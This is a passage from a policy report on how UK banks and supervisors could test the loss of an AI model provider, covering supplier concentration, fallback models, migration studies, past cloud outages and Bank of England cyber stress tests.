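Imagine a sector with 200 AI systems and 12 model providers. Twenty of the systems are the main model behind an important service.

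| Provider | AI systems | Share of systems | Contribution to the index | Important services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 24 | 12% | 144 | 14 |
| Eleven others, 16 systems each | 176 | 8% each | 11 × 64 = 704 | 6 |
| Total | 200 | 100% | 848 | 20 |

If Provider A failed, 14 of the 20 important services would lose their main model, a loss share of 70%. The index of 848 still looks like a healthy spread of suppliers because it gives a tool that drafts meeting notes the same weight as one that releases payments.

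Calculating the index for the 20 important services alone would reveal the problem. Provider A supports 14 of them, so if six other providers supported one each, the index would be 70² + 6 × 5², or 5,050. But the supervisor can calculate this only if it knows who provides the models. If each service ran on software from a different vendor, and the registers listed only the vendors, every supplier would appear to have a 5% share and the index would fall to 500, even though Provider A still supported 14 of the services.

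The loss share counts a small insurer's claims service and a large bank's payments equally, although a supervisor could correct this by weighting services by customers or by the value they handle. It also ignores fallbacks, so a high loss share shows where to test but cannot by itself predict that services will fail. Measuring how trouble at one firm spreads to others needs a separate calculation.

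### Whether it is too early to test

Sarah Breeden told MPs in April that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk. A map of which services depend on which provider would help check that claim. Until one exists, surveys offer some support for it. Wraight reports that UK firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Lagarde also described most current uses as having limited autonomy. Garvey and colleagues found that four of the industry's five most common uses were back-office functions.

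But an AI system's autonomy is a poor measure of how much a firm depends on it. If the hypothetical bank required staff to approve every decision its fraud model suggested, the survey would count the model as decision support. Payments would still pile up without the model, because staff could not work through 10,000 alerts a day from scratch. In the full UK survey, 80% of firms used agents for decision support, and 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules.

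The share of highly material systems fell, but their number rose. Third parties supplied 35% of these systems in 2024 and 53% in 2026, so the number they supplied must have grown by at least half. Some of that growth may come from a change in which firms answered, and the regulators warned against direct comparisons. The survey also covers older kinds of machine learning, such as a credit-scoring model that a vendor trained years ago, so the figures overstate dependence on frontier AI providers by an unknown amount. Firms expect the problem to grow, with 40% rating critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern now and 63% expecting to do so within one to three years.

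If Breeden's description still holds, a sector-wide test in 2027 would take up a lot of staff time and find few breaches of impact tolerances. But if adoption is moving as fast as the newer figures suggest, waiting for proof of systemic dependence would mean testing too late, because the exercises themselves take so long. The 2026 CORST will take more than a year from start to published findings.

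The map should come first because it would cost much less than a full test and would show who is right. It could start with the ten UK firms that reported the most AI systems, since they accounted for 43% of the total. If several of them relied on the same provider for payments or claims, the Bank would have good reason to test the loss of that provider in the next available round. If the map showed mostly drafting and coding tools, the Bank could put off the test and repeat the mapping every year.

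## What replaces a lost model, and how well

The hypothetical bank in the first section has 30 hours between losing its fraud model and breaching its limit on delayed payments. Its options in those hours depend mostly on what it prepared beforehand. The fallbacks most like the lost model need the least preparation, but the same event often removes them too.

### Six kinds of fallback

An older model from the same provider is the easiest replacement to arrange, because the bank keeps its contract and connection and changes only the model's name. Anthropic makes a similar switch when Fable 5's classifier blocks a request and Opus 4.8 answers it. An older model covers the loss of a newer one, but if the bank loses the provider, it loses both models.

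The bank can also buy the same model through a second cloud company. The answers should be the same, so the bank has little to retest, and the service survives if the first cloud breaks down. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers. Where model companies gave a cause for a disruption, the most common was a cloud service they relied on, at 27% of cases. The figure is rough because 95% of status reports gave no cause. A second cloud does not help against a government order, as when Fable 5 disappeared from every cloud in June. The law firm Steptoe concluded that firms should not let anything critical depend on a single tool or model.

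A rival's model remains available after any event that affects only the original provider, including insolvency and the end of a contract. It costs more to prepare because the bank needs a second contract and a second set of prompts, the written instructions for the model. Both providers could fail together if they rent computers from the same cloud company, or if a government order covers several companies' models.

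An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run a copy. If the bank runs the copy on its own computers, no provider can switch it off. A government could still forbid the bank to use it, and the bank has to pay for specialised chips that may sit idle for most of the year. A smaller model can be the better choice. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, gave five models the same financial tasks repeatedly. At the setting meant to remove randomness, two small models returned identical output every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time. Identical answers help a bank explain a decision to an auditor, although a model can be consistently wrong.

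Conventional software can take over part of the work. Banks screened payments with fixed rules long before language models existed. Suppose the hypothetical bank keeps a rule that releases held payments to people the customer has paid before, and it clears 6,000 of the 10,000 payments held each day. Staff then face 4,000 a day and can clear 2,000, so the first breach comes after 48 hours instead of 30. The rule would have to clear 8,000 a day to prevent a breach. It would probably let through some fraud that the model would have stopped, and the bank has to decide in advance how much to accept.

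Staff are the last resort and the only fallback that needs no replacement technology, but there are rarely enough of them.

| Fallback | Losses it survives | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, same provider | An outage, order or withdrawal that affects only the newer model | Provider-wide outage, contract termination, regional block, insolvency |
| Same model, another cloud | An outage at the first cloud, or on the provider's own servers | Government order, safety withdrawal, recall under AI law, and in time insolvency |
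| Rival's model | Any loss confined to one provider | An outage at a cloud both use, or an order covering both companies |
| Open-weight model on the firm's computers | All six causes of loss | A fault in those computers, or a ban on using that model |
| Conventional software | All six | Cases too complicated for its rules |
| Staff | All six | More work than they can finish in time |

### Switching to another model

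A move to a rival's model takes six steps. The bank can do most of the work before anything goes wrong.

| Step | Before the loss | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Connect to the second provider and put the model's name in a setting | Notice the loss, decide to switch, change the setting |
| Prompts and tool definitions | Write a second set for the fallback model | Correct whatever has changed since |
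| Quality tests | Collect test cases and run both models on them | Rerun them if the fallback model is a newer version |
| Risk validation | Approve the fallback for named services, with limits | Check a sample of live decisions |
| Data protection and contracts | Sign the contract and settle where customers' data may go | Nothing, if the bank has done this; otherwise very little is possible |
| Computing quota | Reserve enough for full volume | Ask for more, when other customers may be asking too |

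Developers often write the model's name into the program itself, so routing requests to a replacement can require code changes. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined 3,933 changes to public software, most of them made to move off models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. In 94% of the changes, developers edited source code, not just a settings file. A typical application that only sent prompts needed six new lines in two files, and a typical agent needed 63 in five.

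Some coding agents are much harder to move to another provider. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven agents, describes Claude Code and Codex as unable to switch easily because each relies on features or formats specific to its maker's models. Others, such as OpenHands and Aider, reach more than 100 models through a shared translation layer, LiteLLM, which makes switching quick but adds another component that can fail.

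The bank cannot decide in advance whether to switch on a particular night. Most Claude incidents in 2026 ended within an hour, so a bank that switched every time would make many unnecessary changes, each of which could introduce errors. If it waits to see how serious the outage is, it uses up part of its 30 hours. A rule fixed beforehand, such as switching after four hours without a response, at least spares staff from arguing about the decision during the outage.

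Tool definitions describe the actions that a model may request, such as looking up an account. Models interpret these descriptions differently, so the fallback model's definitions need testing along with its prompts. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the next-best model from a different provider, ranked by the skill the service needs, and recording the gap in Elo points, a rating scale from chess. The bank can then decide how large a gap it will tolerate. Every fallback also needs its own security, legal and risk review before it goes into use, which a bank is unlikely to complete in 30 hours.

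Contracts and data rules can eliminate candidates before anyone tests their quality. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. Verint's internal vetting ruled out many models over bias, licensing or where the data would go. Only one of the five finalists, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, was available in all four non-US regions the paper lists, and it could not process files, so Verint had to choose two replacements.

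A quota is the amount of work a provider lets each customer send in a given time. A bank that has only tried out its second provider may have a small quota. If the hypothetical bank's quota covers 1,000 alerts a day, the fallback model and staff together clear just under 3,000 of the 10,000 daily alerts, and the first breach comes after about 34 hours instead of 30. The bank would need a quota of about 8,400 alerts a day to stay within its tolerance indefinitely.

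### How well prompts and agents survive the move

Prompts written for one model usually work on another, but the few failures can matter a great deal. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, whose software turns questions into database searches, moved between OpenAI models. Its prompts had passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but they passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Some answers came back in a format that Tursio's software could not read, and a column called TIMES_LATE, which counted late payments, was mistaken for a date. Rewritten prompts restored the score to 100% on GPT-4.1. Tursio then drew up 110 test questions from its customers' past use to find such failures faster the next time it changed models.

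Average scores can hide this kind of damage. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions from three public tests 50 times each to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three tests, yet up to 8.3% of the questions in a test became reliably worse. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but almost the same when the marking ignored small formatting differences. A person might not notice those differences, but a payment system that expects an exact format could reject the answer.

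Results for moves between different companies' models are mixed. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model raised the average score of another in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16. The prompt that helped its own model most made five others worse. Chess puzzles differ greatly from fraud screening. *Harness^2* (2026) is more encouraging about agents. The set-up tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash also improved three other models, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 points on one kind of task and 1.1 on the other. At Verint, neither manual nor automatic rewriting produced a prompt clearly better than the original, and the replacement models answered at least as well as the old one, Claude 3 Haiku. But Claude 3 Haiku was a small model from an earlier generation, and a frontier model would be harder to match.

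Agents raise a further difficulty because they work from a record of what they have already done. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. The new model picked up habits from the old one's record, such as how detailed its search queries were. Weaker models generally did better with a stronger model's record than with their own, and stronger models did worse after inheriting a weaker one's.

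In an outage, a bank will usually move from a stronger model to a weaker one, so it should pass on the full record. The danger comes when the main model returns and continues from the fallback's record. In one pairing, summarising the weaker model's record first raised the stronger model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9, still below its score without any switch. The experiments covered only open-weight models and no financial tasks, but they are a good reason to test the switch back as well.

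All these researchers studied moves that developers had time to plan. A bank that switched overnight would probably do worse.

### What happened when people lost ChatGPT

Italy banned ChatGPT in spring 2023 while neighbouring countries kept access, so researchers could compare them. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. GitHub is a site where programmers share code. Italian users affiliated with an organisation normally had a roughly 2.4% chance of releasing software on a given day. That chance fell by about half over the first two business days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of their activity did not fall significantly, nor did the work of unaffiliated users.

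The quick recovery may not mean that people had learned to manage without ChatGPT, because Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time. A bank could not let its staff use such tools. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes another study of the ban, which found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of users' work, and found that less experienced users improved without ChatGPT. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had built their work around it.

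Wu used his registry for a much later test, matching outages with the activity of automated traders on the Ethereum blockchain, where new trading programs and trades are both publicly recorded. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing a new program fell to 0.67 of its usual level, with a plausible range of 0.49 to 0.92. It dipped again two days later and then rebounded. Programs already running kept trading at their normal rate. These programs have to act within seconds and cannot wait for a cloud model to reply, so this result is little evidence about a bank service that calls a model for every decision. The findings do suggest that a bank whose engineers lose their coding tools would have delayed releases before failed payments.

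Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that share trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with fresh news. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%, with no effect in a placebo test. An investor who loses ChatGPT can delay a trade with little harm. A bank has much less freedom to delay a customer's payment, so these modest percentages are a poor guide to the harm from losing a model used in an important business service.

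### Staff and fading skills

The hypothetical bank would need five times its round-the-clock capacity to check all 10,000 alerts by hand. It could borrow people from other departments, but they would need training and access to customers' records, and few teams can work round the clock for 19 days. Staff are a realistic fallback for a small number of urgent cases, or for the few that simpler software cannot resolve.

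Staff who take over from a lost model also have to remember how to do the work. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. Participants put off some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower-quality writing. All ten reported that relying on the models had held back their skills, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Some also found that they understood their work better without help. The study was very small, and most participants were students or in their twenties. The researchers chose them because they depended on the tools, and did not measure their skills before and after.

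However, Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down. Those agents still talked to customers themselves, so they practised the job every day and perhaps learned from the assistant's suggestions. Fraud staff who only approve a model's decisions get less practice. The economic model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) assumes that workers who have handed more of their thinking to AI lose more output in an outage, but nobody has measured how much skill a bank's staff would lose.

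A bank could cheaply find out how well its fraud team would work without the model by giving the team a sample of alerts each month without the model's suggestions, and recording how many they clear and how many they get wrong. The exercise would also keep them in practice.

### What banks have done since June 2026

Banks outside the United States had the clearest reason to act. Risk.net's *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* reported that the June restrictions were pushing foreign banks to diversify because they feared losing access to the best models again. Some European regulators had also privately raised concerns about concentration. Cost was another motive. But a bank that sends easy work to one provider's cheap model and hard work to another's expensive one has a fallback only if the cheap model can do the hard work.

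Regional restrictions also narrowed the choice of fallback. *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026) reported on 18 June, while Fable 5 was still off, that the bank had followed Goldman Sachs, which made a similar move in April. An international bank may therefore need a different fallback in each country.

Banks looked poorly prepared to stop a model even before the suspension. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 10 June 2026) describes a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks and so has an interest in finding gaps. The study concerned misbehaving models rather than unavailable ones, but a bank that cannot switch off a model on purpose has probably never seen the service run without it.

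### Fallbacks on paper and under load

To show that a fallback model works, a bank has to turn off its main model and run the service at full volume on the replacement, long enough for any queues and errors to appear. Naming a second model in a plan, even with a contract for it, does not show this.

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 750 switches to a second model in the middle of a conversation. When their system forwarded the whole conversation, the second model remembered earlier facts 99.2% of the time, against almost never when it forwarded only the last message. The comparison is a little unfair, since they built the weaker version to discard the history, and both work for a company that runs such a system. Their load test is more useful because it exposed a fault that a test with a few requests would have missed. With 100 conversations running at once, software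 that kept retrying at fixed intervals exceeded the fallback provider's strict request limit and locked itself out. Waiting longer after each failure and varying the delay at random fixed the problem.

Plans for replacing a model also go unused. Kim estimates that 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date, although the providers had usually given at least two months' notice. Only 40% of the late changes were repairs to a live service, so not every late mover had suffered a breakdown. But applications that already had a layer for switching models moved almost as late as the rest, and projects that had been through one retirement moved no earlier at the next. Kim studied public software, much of it small, and a bank should do better, but neither a switching layer nor past experience is good evidence that a firm is ready.

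In about 8% of the genuine moves, the software had concealed the missing model, for instance by returning an empty result. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A fraud check that approved every payment when its model was missing would look healthy on a dashboard but be far more dangerous than one that let payments queue.

A supervisor could therefore ask each firm when it last turned off the main model, what share of normal volume the fallback carried, for how long, and how many decisions changed. Sending a tenth of the alerts to the second provider every day would help the hypothetical bank keep its prompts and approvals for that provider current, though it would have to maintain both setups. It would still need an occasional full-volume test, and even that would not show whether the provider could serve many other banks on the same day.

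## What large cloud and software outages showed

There is no public record of the June 2026 suspension stopping a bank service, so test designers have to use evidence from other kinds of supplier. Since 2024, Amazon Web Services, the security company CrowdStrike and Google Cloud have each caused a serious failure at financial firms, and each has published an account of what went wrong. These accounts give causes and times in far more detail than a status page does, though suppliers have a reason to stress how rare their mistakes were.

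### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

DynamoDB is an AWS database that many other AWS services use to keep track of their work. Software finds it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one of the programs that update this directory in its Northern Virginia region was running late and overwrote a newer list of addresses with an old one. Another of these programs then deleted the old list in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no address in that region. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers had to fix it.

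| UK time, 20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:48 am | DynamoDB's address disappears |
| 8:38 am | Engineers identify the cause |
| 10:25 am | Engineers restore the address |
| 12:14 pm | Engineers start restarting the system that manages AWS's rented servers |
| 6:36 pm | New servers start normally again |
| 10:20 pm | The event ends, by AWS's account |
| 12:05 pm, 21 October | AWS restores the last database clusters |

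The original fault lasted less than three hours, but most of the day's disruption came afterwards, because the system that manages the servers had lost contact with them while DynamoDB was down. It tried to re-register them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and were requeued. AWS had no established procedure for this. Servers that were already running kept working, but for several hours customers who tried to start new ones mostly got errors. A bank would therefore have had its fallback that morning if it was already running, but might not have been able to start one.

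The AWS outage disrupted services at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland for several hours, according to the IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. Computer Weekly reported that the tax authority, HMRC, also had trouble. In the United States, the outage affected Robinhood, Coinbase and Chime, according to InvestmentNews' *AWS outage highlights how RIAs can weather cloud failures* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage as evidence of the dependence on third parties that led the Treasury to make its first designations in July 2026.

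### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows users an update meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed the machines. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the main fault was a mismatch in the number of inputs, which CrowdStrike's validation had missed.

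The CrowdStrike failure affected 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the banking sector an estimated $1.15 billion, according to TechRadar's *UK finance regulator wants businesses to better prepare for IT meltdowns* (2024). Recovery took more than a week. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows sensors were online again by the evening of 29 July, and that the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

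Yet the Financial Conduct Authority's *CrowdStrike outage* reported "minimal consumer harm" in Britain. Both findings can be true because a bank can spend heavily repairing its computers while customers' payments go through. The regulator also observed that firms that had mapped their important business services knew which systems to restore first.

A single CrowdStrike update broke many customers' machines at once, although CrowdStrike itself kept operating. An AI provider could cause a similar failure by changing a model or its safeguards for all customers at the same time. The FCA advised firms to test updates before installing them and to release them to one group of users at a time. A bank that uses a hosted model can follow this advice only if the provider lets it stay on the old version for a while.

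### UniSuper, May 2024

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund that had more than 647,000 members in 2024. In early 2023, Google staff used an internal tool to set up one of the fund's private clouds, a group of servers reserved for one customer. They left one setting blank, so the tool gave the cloud a one-year term by default. When the year ended, Google's systems deleted it without warning, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024).

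UniSuper kept a duplicate at a second site, but the deletion removed both copies. A joint statement by the fund and Google, published by UniSuper (2024), described the sites as "two geographies". Google's later report describes two zones in a single region, which would have been less separate than members might have assumed.

UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024) begins on 2 May. Members could log in again on 9 May, and the last online services returned on 15 May. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup* reports nine days without online services, which would put the start at about 30 April. Pension payments and investment continued throughout, but members had to send in forms to withdraw a lump sum or change their investments. A supervisor who checked only pension payments would have missed this disruption.

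UniSuper had also stored backups with another supplier. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) argues that without them the fund would have lost everything it kept with Google, but Google says that backups in its own storage also survived and helped the recovery. In UniSuper's *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025), chief technology officer Steve McGregor summarises an outside audit and calls the multi-cloud backups crucial to restoring data quickly. The outside copies may therefore have sped up the recovery rather than prevented the data from being lost. But UniSuper could not have known beforehand that the backups in Google's storage would survive the deletion, and even with good copies it needed up to two weeks to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications.

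### The record in 2026

In March 2026 there were reports of physical damage to an Amazon facility in the Middle East, which no software fix can reverse. On 20 May, Google Cloud took Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software, offline by blocking its account, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

Then several large organisations had outages within a week. The table is based on Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

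| Date in November | Organisation | Official explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | Defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 | US Federal Aviation Administration | Malfunction in its own network |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in its internal hardware systems |
| 16 | United Airlines | Internal system outage |
| 17 | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 | Marriott | Technical issue |
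| 17 | US National Security Agency | Failure during routine maintenance, which the director of national intelligence linked to security patching |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage. Several of the failures followed updates or maintenance, but each organisation was changing its own systems.

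The JPMorgan failure is the most useful of these for a bank supervisor. The bank said the problem was its own and not systemic. Customers of other banks still had trouble with transfers to and from Chase accounts, although the Zelle payment network was working (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). A bank that used no AI could likewise have payments stuck at another bank that had lost its fraud model.

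### What a test designer can reuse

**Shared components often go unnoticed until they fail.** During the AWS outage, some customers could not sign in to the management console even for regions outside Virginia. Users of Redshift, an AWS database for analysis, had queries fail in every region if they logged in with one common type of credential, because Redshift relied on a service in Virginia to check it. In Britain, the FCA found that some firms affected by the CrowdStrike failure supported other regulated firms' important business services. UniSuper's second site failed because it belonged to the same subscription as the first. A test should therefore check what each fallback has in common with the service it replaces, including the login system and the account that pays for it.

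**Official updates can be early, late or incomplete.** Converge Digest quotes AWS as saying just before midnight UK time that it had restored all services, though some backlogs remained. AWS later reported that some Redshift clusters had stayed unavailable for another 12 hours. The FCA found that the timing and completeness of firms' CrowdStrike notifications also varied widely. An exercise that tells participants at the outset exactly what has failed would omit the hours they would otherwise spend finding out.

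**The tools needed for recovery can fail too.** AWS had to repair some of its own internal tools before it could make further progress, and its customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. Amazon Connect, which companies use to run call centres, had intermittent faults until 9:20 pm UK time. Some callers heard only silence, and some staff could not sign in. A bank that planned to move work from software to telephone staff could have lost both at once. A bank would face a similar problem if its engineers relied on an AI provider's coding agent to move it away from that provider's models. After the CrowdStrike failure, firms told the FCA it was important to keep stakeholders' contact details up to date and available both online and offline.

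**Backlogs outlast the outage.** Two days after restoring its last online service, UniSuper was still processing old requests. It put members in hardship first, handled the rest in the order they had arrived, and backdated investment changes to the dates they would have had without the outage. It warned members not to resubmit requests, because they might be paid twice. A bank would have to make similar choices, and supervisors can use a test to check whether it has made them in advance.

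After a two-day outage of its fraud model, the hypothetical bank with 10,000 held payments a day would have 16,000 payments waiting. Even if the model then processed them instantly and passed the usual 5% to staff, staff would have 800 cases on top of their normal 500 a day. At 2,000 cases a day, they would need about 13 more hours to catch up, while the model's status page showed it as healthy.

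### Where the comparison with AI fails

After its cloud outage, UniSuper got its own software back. A customer can copy its data and programs to a second supplier, but not a closed model. It can keep only related material, such as prompts, test cases and records of past decisions. Any substitute will behave differently, and may do worse on some tasks even if its average score is better. A cloud recovery is largely complete once the systems are running and the backlog is cleared, but a bank that switches to a substitute model also has to check whether its decisions are still right.

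How long a loss lasts also depends on its cause. AWS engineers could work on the fault, and most of the disruption was over within 15 hours. UniSuper's outage lasted much longer, but on 6 May the fund told members that services would start to return on 9 May, and they did. Engineers could not have restored Fable 5 in June 2026, because its return depended on negotiations between Anthropic and the US government. A bank that waits for a legal order to be lifted, as it would wait for a technical fault to be fixed, may breach its impact tolerance before it starts to switch providers.

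Cloud failures are also easier to notice than a decline in a model's performance. When DynamoDB's address disappeared, software that tried to connect failed at once, but a model that has become worse at its task still returns fluent answers. If the hypothetical bank's fraud model deteriorated, it might go on clearing 9,500 of the 10,000 held payments while letting more fraud through, and no queue would form to alert anyone.

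AWS designed its support centre to bypass a subsystem that checks customers' accounts if the subsystem failed to respond properly. During the outage the subsystem did respond, but with invalid information, so the support centre did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers. A bank that switches to its fallback only when it receives an error message would miss a degraded model for the same reason. To detect one, the bank would need to check samples of the model's decisions continuously, which few cloud recovery plans have reason to include.

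### Whether cloud tests already cover AI

Supervisors could object that they already test for the loss of a technology supplier. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) says firms should consider outages like those at AWS, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare in their testing, and the Bank of England's 2026 CORST includes the disruption of a cloud company. Bank of England staff have also worked through a cyberattack on a hypothetical technology provider during financial stress. They found that the attack could damage market confidence and make cash harder to obtain, and that the sector's guidance on disconnecting and reconnecting helped limit the harm.

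A cloud outage test partly covers the loss of an AI provider. If a bank reaches its model through one cloud company, a cloud outage removes the model too, and the bank can practise switching. Either kind of test would also reveal basic weaknesses. The FCA recognises that many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance if a third-party provider had a significant outage, and those firms would probably struggle without an AI provider as well.

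A firm can pass a cloud test by moving its software to another region or cloud company, but that would not have brought back Fable 5 in June. Reconnection guidance is also of little use when the supplier has no model to reconnect to. A scenario in which only the cloud fails does not trigger the following losses.

| Loss | What differs from a cloud outage |
|---|---|
| Government order | Every cloud is running, but none of them may serve the model |
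| Contract termination or regional block | One firm or country loses access, so there is no general outage to report |
| Provider's safety withdrawal | The model may return with new safeguards and need testing again |
| Provider's insolvency | The computers work, but the model may never return |
| Silent degradation | The service appears to be working and its answers get worse |

A supervisor could cover most of these in its usual cloud scenario by letting the cloud recover on the first evening and then telling firms that the model is not coming back.

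## What earlier operational stress tests measured

Since 2022 the Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Danish authorities have run operational stress tests of banks and published some of what they learned. Most of the scenarios were cyberattacks. The tests assume that a firm's defences have already failed and examine how it would keep its services going, so the method also works for disruptions that don't involve an attacker. Baudino (2026), in *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, suggests using it for other shocks, such as a faulty software update or the sudden cancellation of a banking licence for geopolitical reasons. The loss of an AI provider would be another such shock.

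### Altered payment details in 2022

The Bank of England's 2022 Cyber Stress Test (CST22) covered a retail payments scheme, which carries the ordinary transfers of households and businesses. The Bank invited systemic firms and some smaller ones to take part voluntarily. In the scenario, an attacker with an inside accomplice changed payee details at two firms at once to send customers' money to the wrong accounts, and the firms confirmed the attack outside business hours. Participants worked out their responses in a desk-based exercise. They could adapt the scenario to their own systems as long as it stayed equally severe.

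The Bank wanted to know how quickly firms could tell what had gone wrong, and how missed payments would affect the financial system. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) distinguished contingencies from mitigants. A contingency is another way of making the payment, such as a different payment system. A mitigant limits the harm while the payment is stuck, for instance by extending a customer's overdraft or providing emergency cash. Firms need both, and Breeden and Mackinnon told them to consider how much work their fallback systems could handle. A bank with a tiny quota at its second AI provider would have trouble showing that it had enough fallback capacity.

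The letter also asked the industry to review how it would take joint decisions out of hours, when the usual committees might be too slow. The June 2026 suspension showed the need for this, because it began in the early hours of a Saturday in London.

The Bank did not pass or fail firms. It sent the findings both to firms that took part and to those that did not. All of them had to show by March 2025, through their own testing, that they could stay within their impact tolerances in scenarios this severe, or invest until they could.

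### How the tolerance for payments changed

CST22 also led the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) to revise its system-wide tolerance for payments. The Bank of England's *FPC Summary and Record March 2023* gives the old and new versions.

| | Set in March 2021 | Revised in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The system should be able to make critical payments by the end of the day they are due | The same |
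| Disruptions covered | Cyber incidents | All operational disruptions |
| If rushing to recover would do more harm than missing the deadline | The FPC accepted that this could happen | Firms should prepare and test other ways to limit the harm |
| If a firm cannot recover until a third party does | Not mentioned | Firms should prepare and test other ways to limit the harm |

Only the revised version clearly covers the loss of an AI provider through a government order or an insolvency, because neither is a cyber incident. The new provision on third parties is also relevant, although the FPC's example was a disrupted payment or settlement system rather than a software supplier.

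A bank could also use that provision as an excuse. If it had built its fraud checks around one model, it might argue that it could not restore payments until the provider resumed service. But whether recovery is impossible depends partly on what the bank did beforehand, so a supervisor would need to ask whether the bank could have had another model or simpler software ready, and allow the exception only if it could not.

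### Government debt settlement in 2024

The 2024 test (CST24) moved to wholesale markets, where financial firms deal with each other. It simulated a disruption to firms' connection with the system that settles UK government debt trades, according to a 2026 speech by an FPC member on the Bank of England website. Universal and specialist banks took part. Insurers and building societies modelled the disruption as customers, and a firm that runs market infrastructure joined the workshops.

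The scenario had three versions: a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one, and one that lasted longer. Participants modelled the financial effects of a central version in detail, then answered shorter questions about what would change if the Bank changed particular assumptions. A test of a lost AI provider could use the same method to compare a two-day loss with a 19-day one without modelling both in detail.

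Regulation Tomorrow (2025) summarised the finding that some wholesale payments are so complex and bespoke that they may have no substitute, and customers could not simply switch to another bank. The Bank advised customers to plan for their provider being unavailable for an extended period. In an AI scenario, the harm may likewise fall on firms that never bought the model.

Some participants chose to process no transactions during the disruption. They expected a partial service to make their records harder to reconcile later, or thought the FCA's rule on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritising some customers. The FCA replied that processing payments strictly in order of arrival was more likely to break the rule than prioritising the payments that mattered most to markets and financial stability.

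That answer would help the hypothetical bank with 10,000 held payments a day. Staff can review 2,000 a day, so if 1,500 of the held payments are critical, they could clear those and 500 others. The bank would still breach its own 24-hour limit for most of the rest, but it could meet the FPC's tolerance. If staff worked in order of arrival, even critical payments would be more than a day late from the second morning. The bank can prioritise only if its records identify critical payments, and CST24 prompted firms to check whether their own records do this.

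Participants were good at modelling scenarios but did not fully understand the FPC's tolerance, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*. Customer relationship managers, who may be the first to hear from a worried client, were not always familiar with their firm's contingency plans.

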